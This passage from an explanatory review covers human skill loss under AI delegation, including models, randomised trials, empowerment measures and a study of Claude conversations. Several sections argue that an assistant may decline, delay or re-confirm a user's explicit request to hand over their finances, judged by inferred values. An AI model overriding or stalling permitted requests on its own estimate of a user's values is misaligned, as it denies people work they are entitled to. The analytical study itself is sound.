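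A better assistant makes practice harder to justify. If the assistant scored 0.95, practice would need 40 rounds to become the better choice, and if it scored 1, practice would never do so.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) instead proposes that the person and the AI should do as well as possible together, provided that regular tests with the AI switched off show no decline in what the person can do. In the example, the two could meet this condition by taking turns, with the person going first and a test after every second round. But they would score only 7.1 over ten rounds, which is worse than either extreme, because the person never gets good enough to beat the AI. In the paper's own simulations, preventing skill loss was also not enough to make the pair outperform the better of the two working alone.

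### When reliance responds to results

In the example, somebody decides at the start who will do the task. Real people tend to delegate more when delegating seems to work. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this with two quantities that change together, competence $c$ and the share of tasks delegated $p$:

$$\dot{c} = c(1-c)\,\big[(1-p)(1-c) - \Delta\,p\,c\big]$$

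$$\dot{p} = \kappa\,p(1-p)\,\big[(1-c)^2 - (1-c_A)^2\big]$$

The dots mean rates of change. In the first equation, practice raises competence and delegation lowers it, and $\Delta$ sets how quickly unused skill fades. In the second, $c_A$ is the assistant's skill, and each squared term is a loss, the squared distance from perfect performance. Reliance grows while the person's loss is larger than the assistant's and shrinks while it is smaller. The number $\kappa$ sets how fast people adjust their reliance.

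If $p$ never changes, competence settles at the same level wherever it started. With $\Delta = 2$ and half of all tasks delegated, that level is 1/3.

If $p$ responds to results, Huang and Vishnoi prove that there are two stable outcomes. Either the person does everything and their competence approaches 1, or they delegate everything and it approaches 0. The outcome depends on their initial competence and how much they delegate at first. With $\Delta = 2$ and an assistant whose skill is 0.5, a person with competence 0.5 ends up delegating everything if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks, and doing everything themselves if they start with less. This threshold is lower for less competent people. By Huang and Vishnoi's approximation, with $\kappa = 3$, it is about 24% for someone with competence 0.4 and 6% for someone with 0.2.

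With a more capable assistant, more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. People reduce delegation only while they outperform the assistant. The better it is, the more skill they must gain before that happens, and they practise less and less in the meantime. If the assistant's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the threshold at which the person with competence 0.5 falls into the low-skill outcome is 11% or less.

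Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts below the assistant's level may do better at first but will eventually perform worse than if they had never had the assistant. In their simulations, the early gains can last much longer when the assistant is more capable, so people may have little warning of the decline.

However, the long-run loss may be small. Someone who delegates everything to an assistant with a skill of 0.95 has a loss of 0.0025 per task, which hardly matters as long as the assistant keeps working. The loss is also relative to a person who practises until they are perfect and so overtakes any assistant, but people can't overtake assistants at chess or long multiplication, however much they practise. The model is therefore most worrying for tasks where people could still overtake the assistant or might have to manage without it.

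Some changes make the low-skill outcome less likely or less bad. If people learn from the assistant's work as strongly as they forget through disuse, their competence under full delegation settles at half the assistant's skill instead of zero. Adding a penalty to each delegated task shifts the tipping point. For example, a penalty of 0.21 per task makes an assistant with a skill of 0.8 only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5. Overestimating the assistant shifts the tipping point the other way, so an assistant that sounds more reliable than it is can do lasting harm.

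*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, October 2026) models a whole population. Each person works either alone or with AI, compares their results with someone else's, and tends to copy whoever is doing better. Working alone builds skill and using AI erodes it. The model also includes an opposing effect that Huang and Vishnoi's lacks, in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI because their output becomes alike. The population has two stable states only if the effect of skill loss is stronger than this loss of value.

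When high and low AI use are both stable, widespread adoption is hard to reverse. If a fully skilled person working alone earns 1, then in a simplified version of the model the basic payoff from using AI has to reach 0.93 before the population switches to it, but has to fall to 0.33 before people switch back. When Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill separately, the thresholds are much closer together, at 0.96 and 0.79, because people who have kept working alone are still good at it and have less reason to follow everyone else.

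This protection is strongest when people stick with one way of working for a long time, but that is also when the population splits into the highly skilled and the dependent. Two populations in which 40% of people use AI can have nearly the same average skill, even if most people are moderately skilled in one and hardly anyone is in the other. The average from a skills survey wouldn't distinguish them.

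The most direct remedy is to preserve more skill while people use AI. In the simplified version, the second stable state disappears if long-term AI users keep at least about 73% of full skill. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that AI use doesn't always erode skill, and that relearning may be harder after long disuse than their equations imply.

### What randomized trials found

Neither group fitted its model to data on real people. The best experimental evidence for the mechanism comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, and the other had no help. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning,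 and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

The table shows results on the final three problems. The effect sizes are differences between the groups in standard deviations.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
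| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet this threshold by asking the AI for answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. The second trial used a test taken before anyone had help, and the effect on solving fell by more than half, so −0.20 is the better estimate for fractions.

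How people use the AI seems to affect how well they later do without it. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

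These trials support only part of what the models assume. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, with the test straight afterwards. People could miss some practice or lose patience in that time, but not forget how fractions work, so the trials provide little evidence on how fast unused skills fade. Losing a helpful tool may also discourage people. The other group in the second and third trials lost a sidebar too, but it contained only worked examples they had already seen or general test-taking tips, so the comparison doesn't rule out this effect.

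Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels slow. If so, recovery may be harder than in the ten-round example, where people go straight back to practising when the assistant disappears. People who find the work slow may skip it, and then they learn nothing from it.

### Help that steers people toward learning

An assistant can also try to help and teach at the same time. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for tasks such as driving, where a person and a program share the controls. The method is based on the idea from educational psychology that people learn most from challenges just beyond what they can manage alone.

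The method first estimates how much a person could learn in each situation. This "learnability" is the difference between their expected score from there with help and without it. It is low if the situation is so easy that they need no help, or so hard that help makes no difference. The program then scores several short plans on a weighted sum of average learnability and task reward, and takes the first step of the best one. In the basic algorithm, it also gives less help where learnability is high, so that people can see the effects of their own actions.

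Srivastava and colleagues first tried this on simulated students in the Lunar Lander game. Students trained with the method later landed on their own more often than students trained with three other kinds of assistance or with none. They also crashed far less during training than students who had no assistance.

Sixty people then took part in two driving-simulator studies, with ten in each condition. In the racing study, they drove two laps alone, two practice laps and two more alone. During practice they had the new method, ordinary blended control (80% program, 20% driver) or no help. Drivers who practised with no help improved their lap times most. Those who used the new method improved about five times as much as those with blended control, and had about half as many collisions in practice as those with no help. They also did better than the drivers with no help on smoothness and similarity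 to an expert's driving.

In the parking study, people who had used the new method improved more than seven times as much as those with blended control when they started from an unfamiliar angle. The ratio may be this large mostly because the blended group barely improved. The differences were less clear from familiar angles, and blended control was the safest during practice. The sessions lasted only about an hour, so the studies also can't show whether the gains last.

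The method's measure of learnability identifies where help improves performance most, which isn't always where people learn most. Suppose a driver scores 0.2 alone and 0.9 with help on one corner, and 0.6 alone and 0.9 with help on another. The method would direct them to the first corner, even if the program is doing something there that no novice could learn in an afternoon.

### Planning as if the assistant might fail

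*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes a way to discourage dependence that doesn't require a teaching method. The designer gives the assistant a model of the world in which, at every step, it might stop working temporarily or for good. The paper suggests setting the chance of this above $1-\gamma_r$, where $\gamma_r$ is the assistant's discount factor. For $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the chance is more than 1% per step, so the assistant plans as if it will stop working, on average, within its planning horizon of about 100 steps.

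In the eight-round example, an assistant that assumed it would be unavailable 5% of the time would leave the task to the person, even if it were always available. This would lower the person's total score by only 0.06, and they would finish with a competence of 0.93 instead of 0.26. But if the designer set this probability at 40%, the assistant would make people practise a task they will do only five times.

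The device protects people's skills only if the assistant models how competence depends on practice. If the assistant expects people to do a task as well after ten years of delegating it as they did before, imagining its own failure gives it a reason to leave them the passwords but not to keep them in practice. The paper allows a person's $\beta$ to depend on the state, so the assistant could predict that an unpractised person would make more mistakes after it fails, which would lower their goal-based power. Heitzig and Potham describe the device as an optional addition and haven't tested it.

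### Skills that are not worth keeping

An assistant shouldn't try to protect every skill. Srivastava and colleagues give two reasons to care about a person's skill. It may be the point of the activity, as in racing or rehabilitation, or the person may have to step in when the automation fails. Liu and colleagues add that a person may need one skill to learn another. For example, people who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, even though calculators can handle fractions. If none of these reasons applies, protecting the skill may not be worth the effort.

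The ten-round example leaves out effort. Practice beats delegation by only 0.21 points, or about 0.02 a round, so delegation is better if the person finds the task even slightly tedious. If avoiding the effort is worth 0.1 a round to them, practice needs 20 rounds to come out ahead, and if it is worth more than 0.2, practice never does.

The models also leave out what people do with the time they save by delegating. Someone who hands over their bookkeeping might use those hours to get better at their job. Huang and Vishnoi have a version with two skills, but delegation erodes both.

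A person may also say that they don't want to keep a skill. They know best how tedious they find the task and whether they take pride in it, so the assistant has good reason to believe them on those points. They are less likely to know how fast the skill will fade or how often the assistant will be unavailable. The assistant could tell them these two things once and then do as they ask.

It is probably most useful to tell them how long relearning the skill would take. In the example, three rounds of practice undo five rounds of delegation, and even someone who had lost all competence would be back above 0.6 after five rounds of practice. A skill that comes back this quickly needs little protection. Surgery and foreign languages can take years to learn, and a surgeon or translator who delegates for long enough may not have time to relearn the skill when they need it.

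## What the models say about a request to take over

In the finances case, how well the person could relearn budgeting matters only if they might want to manage their own budget again. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how much that possibility is worth.

Suppose the person gets 6 a month from managing their own money. An assistant that understands their goal earns them 10 a month, and one that misunderstands it loses them 5. The assistant has an 80% chance of understanding, so it earns them an average of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$ a month. Over 12 months, the person gets 72 by managing alone and 84 from an irrevocable handover.

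Now suppose they find out after one month whether the assistant has understood, and can take the job back if it hasn't. The total becomes

$$7 + 0.8 \times 11 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 11 \times 6 = 108.2$$

The assistant's better average performance adds 12 to what the person would get alone, and being able to reverse the handover adds another 24.2. An irrevocable handover beats managing alone only if the assistant has at least a 73% chance of understanding the goal. The threshold falls to 19% if the handover is reversible, because a misunderstanding then lasts only a month.

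If the person's skill fades while the assistant is in charge, they may get only 2 a month when they take over again, and the total falls to 99.4. The total could also fall if, for example, the assistant locks up the savings in its first week, because the person could then take back the job but not the money. Keeping the fallback at 6 would be worth giving up as much as 8.8 in the first month, so the assistant should probably start with actions that are easy to undo.

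The person may also value deciding for themselves, by an amount $v$ for each month in which they do:

| Arrangement | Total over 12 months | Managing alone is better if $v$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Managing alone | $72 + 12v$ | |
| Irrevocable handover | 84 | 1 |
| Reversible handover | $108.2 + 2.2v$ | 3.7 |
| Reversible handover with lost skill | $99.4 + 2.2v$ | 2.8 |

All of this assumes the person notices a misunderstanding promptly, but they have also said "do not ask me". If they have only a 10% chance of noticing it each month, the reversible handover is worth 94.6 instead of 108.2. The assistant can recover most of that difference without asking anything if it sends a short report after the first month.

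### What the request reveals

The assistant doesn't know $v$, but the request is evidence about its value. Suppose before any request it considers $v = 1$ and $v = 8$ equally likely. The average is 4.5, which is above 3.7, so without a request it should leave the finances alone.

Averaged over the year, a reversible handover is better than managing alone by 2.2 a month for a person with $v = 1$ and worse by 3.5 a month for a person with $v = 8$. If people are noisily rational with $\beta = 1$ on this monthly scale, 90% of people with $v = 1$ would ask for the handover, but only 3% of those with $v = 8$ would. After a request, the assistant should therefore be 97% confident that $v = 1$. The average value of $v$ falls to 1.2, so the assistant should take over.

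The same request is much weaker evidence if the person is choosing almost at random, as someone might at midnight after an hour of tax forms. With $\beta = 0.1$, people with $v = 1$ would ask 55% of the time and people with $v = 8$ would ask 41% of the time. The assistant's confidence that $v$ is 1 rises only to 57%, and the average $v$ is still 4.0.

A request is also weaker evidence when the assistant has influenced it. Suppose that after weeks of reminders from the assistant about every late bill, 60% of people with $v = 8$ now ask for a handover, along with the usual 90% of people with $v = 1$. The average $v$ after a request is then 3.8, and the assistant should again leave the finances alone. An assistant that ignored its own influence would take over.

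What the assistant should do with weak evidence depends on whether the handover is reversible. If the average $v$ is 4.0, accepting a reversible handover loses the person only about 3 over the whole year, compared with leaving them in charge. Accepting an irrevocable one loses about 36. The advice of Milli and colleagues to err on the side of obedience therefore seems sound for the reversible request, and much less so for the irrevocable one. (Someone who wants to bind a later self may see the lack of an exit as the whole point, in which case the model gives reversibility too much credit.)

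A request can also come from low confidence. Suppose the person believes they would earn $x$ a month alone, which may differ from the true 6. If they agree that the assistant has an 80% chance of understanding them, they are better off with a reversible handover whenever

$$x + v < 9.7$$

The request is evidence about this sum, not about $v$ alone. Someone who loves managing their money, with $v = 8$, would still hand it over if they thought they were earning only 1 a month. The assistant should show this person their accounts, since they may drop the request once they learn that they have been earning 6. The same figures would not change the mind of someone who finds the job tedious.

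The request is weaker evidence of how much the person trusts the assistant, at least if they can reverse the handover. If their confidence that the assistant understands them rises from 50% to 100%, the limit on $x + v$ rises only from 8.8 to 10. For an irrevocable handover, the limit rises from 2.5 to 10, so a person who knowingly asks for one probably trusts the assistant a great deal.

The person's choice to make this kind of request also gives the assistant information. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between types of feedback a meta-choice. In their example, a person can either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off, and which one they choose is evidence about the reward. An assistant that takes this choice into account can rule out more reward functions than one that considers only the correction or the shutdown. This advantage disappears if people pick the type of feedback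 at random. In the finances case, the person could have corrected one transfer or set a spending limit. If they knew about these alternatives, handing over everything suggests that they don't want to supervise.

The person may also have misunderstood what they were handing over. If they were thinking of the electricity bill, their request is strong evidence about bills but almost no evidence about a five-year account.

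### The same request in bits

Models that measure options don't use the 6, the 10 or the −5, and can be applied without knowing $v$. Suppose the person can carry out any of eight financial plans, such as saving for a flat or paying off a loan early. Their maximum empowerment is then 3 bits. After an irrevocable handover, the assistant picks the plan and the person's empowerment is 0 bits.

If the person can reverse the handover after a month, the result depends on how far ahead the designer looks. Over three weeks, the person still has 0 bits of empowerment. Over a year, they have 3.17 bits, because they can choose among nine plans: they can take the job back and follow any of the original eight, or let the assistant run a ninth that they couldn't manage themselves. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore refuse this handover with the short horizon and accept it with the long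 one, whatever the person wanted.

Effective empowerment leads to a different answer because it depends on the choices the person actually makes. If they used to choose evenly among the eight plans, they had 3 bits. Suppose that after the handover they leave the assistant's plan running 80% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among their own eight. Their effective empowerment falls to 1.32 bits, so an assistant maximising this measure would turn the request down even with a horizon of a year. For someone who had always followed the same plan, the measure is already zero, so even an irrevocable handover would not lower it.

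In goal-based power, the discount factor $\gamma_h$ does the work of a horizon. Treat each plan as a goal, and suppose that the assistant's plan is available at once while the person's own eight are a month away. With $\zeta = 2$, the person has

$$\log_2(1 + 8\gamma_h^2)$$

bits. That is 3.14 if $\gamma_h$ is 0.99 per month and 2.90 if it is 0.9, so a fairly small change in patience reverses the comparison with managing alone. This measure can also register lost skill. If the person is so out of practice that each of their own plans would succeed only 60% of the time, they have 1.93 bits even with the higher discount factor. Maximum empowerment stays at 3.17 if the designer computes it for somebody who makes no mistakes.

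The designer therefore settles most of the question before the person says anything, by choosing a horizon and deciding what counts as reversible. A minimum of 2 bits within a year would allow the reversible handover and forbid the irrevocable one, unless the person could waive the minimum.

### Asking again before obeying

One way to check a doubtful request is to ask for confirmation. In the model from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, asking once was best when a tenth of orders were mistaken. The calculation behind this has a person who wants either A or B and gives the wrong order with probability $\epsilon$. The assistant commits in advance to act once it has heard the same order $k$ times in a row, counting the original. If any confirmation fails, the process starts again. Each order takes one time step, so the person's discounted chance of getting what they want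 is

$$\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right)}$$

With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three, so two orders in all are best. (Heitzig and Potham had written in 2025 that it would ask back twice with these numbers, but the formula supports once.)

The number of orders the assistant should wait for rises with the person's error rate, then falls. With an error rate of 1% the assistant should obey the first order, and with 30% it should wait for three. At 49% it should again obey the first order, because somebody who is nearly guessing will rarely confirm anything, and the delay would outweigh the small gain in accuracy.

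The assistant eventually obeys because a person whose orders never took effect could attain neither A nor B. The paper adds that the assistant has a further reason to delay an irreversible order, since the person keeps the power to decide while it waits. However, the calculation assumes the assistant cares only about the person's power at the moment it sets the rule. The calculation is therefore better evidence about a reversible handover than about an irrevocable one, where most of the effect on the person's power comes later.

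The formula also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. A tired person who makes a request by mistake will probably confirm it if asked thirty seconds later, so the assistant should ask the next morning.

The paper also shows that an assistant able to bind itself in advance never does worse by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. It usually does better, because people can plan around behaviour they can count on. In the finances model, a person who sees only a 50% chance that the assistant will give the job back should value the handover at 96.1, halfway between 84 (if it doesn't) and 108.2 (if it does). A credible promise to return control would raise that value by 12.1.

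The paper also describes a hypothetical assistant that sorts a person's possible goals into groups, designs one policy for each group, and lets the person choose a policy by pressing a labeled button. For finances, the buttons might be "pay my bills", "pay my bills and invest what is left" and "handle everything". A person who wanted only their bills paid would then be less likely to hand over control of their savings by accident.

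### Handing over some cases and keeping others

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to build an assistant for a person who decides case by case whether to delegate. The person sees some facts about a case and the assistant sees others. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and in each category the person either acts themselves or lets the assistant decide without review. They delegate if the assistant's average loss in that category is lower than their own, where loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the correct one.

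In their main example, the person can distinguish four categories and the assistant can distinguish four market conditions, say. These are the correct actions, which one could read as how much cash to keep available:

| What the person sees | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Category 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Category 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
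| Category 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Category 3 might be a year in which the person is about to pay a deposit on a flat, so they know they need 40 in cash whatever the market does. In the other categories, the person's best choice is the average, 12, which gives a loss of 272.

An assistant designed to do as well as possible across all the cases keeps the average of each column, and the person uses it in every category except the third. Their combined average loss is 54.5, compared with 204 for the person alone. The high numbers in category 3 distort the assistant's averages, although it never handles those cases. If the designer leaves those cases out of the averages, the combined loss falls to 5.3.

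If the person handed over all four categories, this improved assistant would do worse than the obvious design, with an average loss of about 268 compared with 202. A designer therefore has to know what kind of request to expect. A person who says "Handle my finances, and do not ask me" gives up the sorting that makes the improved assistant work, and nobody tells the assistant that this is the year of the flat.

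A company may also prefer the delegate that people will use most often. Greenwood and colleagues show that this delegate can be arbitrarily worse for the user than the best one, even when the user and the delegate each see only one yes-or-no fact. Under most of the conditions they examined in that simple setting, the user and the most-used delegate together do worse than the obvious design would alone.

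Finding the best delegate is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. A designer can instead release an assistant, see where people use it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. This process always settles on a design, though sometimes the wrong one. In simulations where the correct action was a sum of independent facts, the results were often close to the best possible.

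The model assumes that people know where the assistant outperforms them. They might learn this from experience, but not if they never look at the results. The model also leaves out people's wish to decide for themselves. Greenwood and colleagues suggest adding this by having the person delegate only when the assistant is better by some margin, but they don't extend their results to that case. In the example, a person who delegates only if it cuts their loss to a quarter would keep every category when offered the obvious design, but hand over three when offered the better one. Refusing a mediocre assistant is therefore only weak evidence that someone wants to keep control.

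### How people hand over decisions in practice

The best large-scale evidence on real requests is *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), which analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One language model removed conversations in which disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on their values. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. No researcher read the conversations, and the descriptions of typical behaviour come from automated summaries of groups of them.

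Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reported the potential for severely distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for severely distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for severely distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Milder handovers of decisions were far more common, at about 1 in 47 conversations for mild cases and 1 in 113 for moderate ones. In a mild case, someone might ask whether to send a message now. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 1.2% of those about business and finance.

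The study doesn't count delegation as harmful in itself. By its definition, losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS isn't disempowering, and neither is choosing to defer to somebody, as long as the person's beliefs, judgments and actions still fit the facts and their values. A person who hands over their finances out of boredom, and gets what they want, isn't disempowered by this standard. But if the handover were irrevocable, it would count as a loss of all 3 bits under maximum empowerment.

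In the conversations that worried the researchers, people usually asked what to do or what to write, and accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency. The potential for disempowerment was also higher among users who showed signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. Some of the most sweeping requests may therefore come from people who, like the midnight taxpayer, are in a state where a request is poor evidence of what they want in general.

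User ratings don't solve this problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had apparently handed a judgment or decision to Claude and acted on it in a way that didn't fit their values. In those cases, users often expressed regret, for instance over a message to a partner that Claude had drafted. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false.

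The high ratings could reflect short-term satisfaction that people later regret or, as *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges, a lasting wish to defer. In the finances model, that is the difference between a tired person with $v = 8$ and a rested one with $v = 1$. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it examines each conversation separately and has no measure of the users' values. It found signs in only 0.018% of conversations that users had actually acted against their values, but this is probably an underestimate, since few people return to the same chat to report a regret.

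The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, would discourage such handovers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and had a standard preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Training on such scores alone is therefore unlikely to teach an assistant when to question a handover.

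These were conversations, mostly about advice or drafts that the user still had to act on, so they are limited evidence about an assistant that moves money for months without consulting the user. The timing of the feedback probably matters most in that case. A thumbs-up on the day of the handover can't depend on whether the assistant has understood the goal, because the user doesn't know that yet. Feedback given after the first monthly report can reflect this, and the user will have lost at most a month by then.
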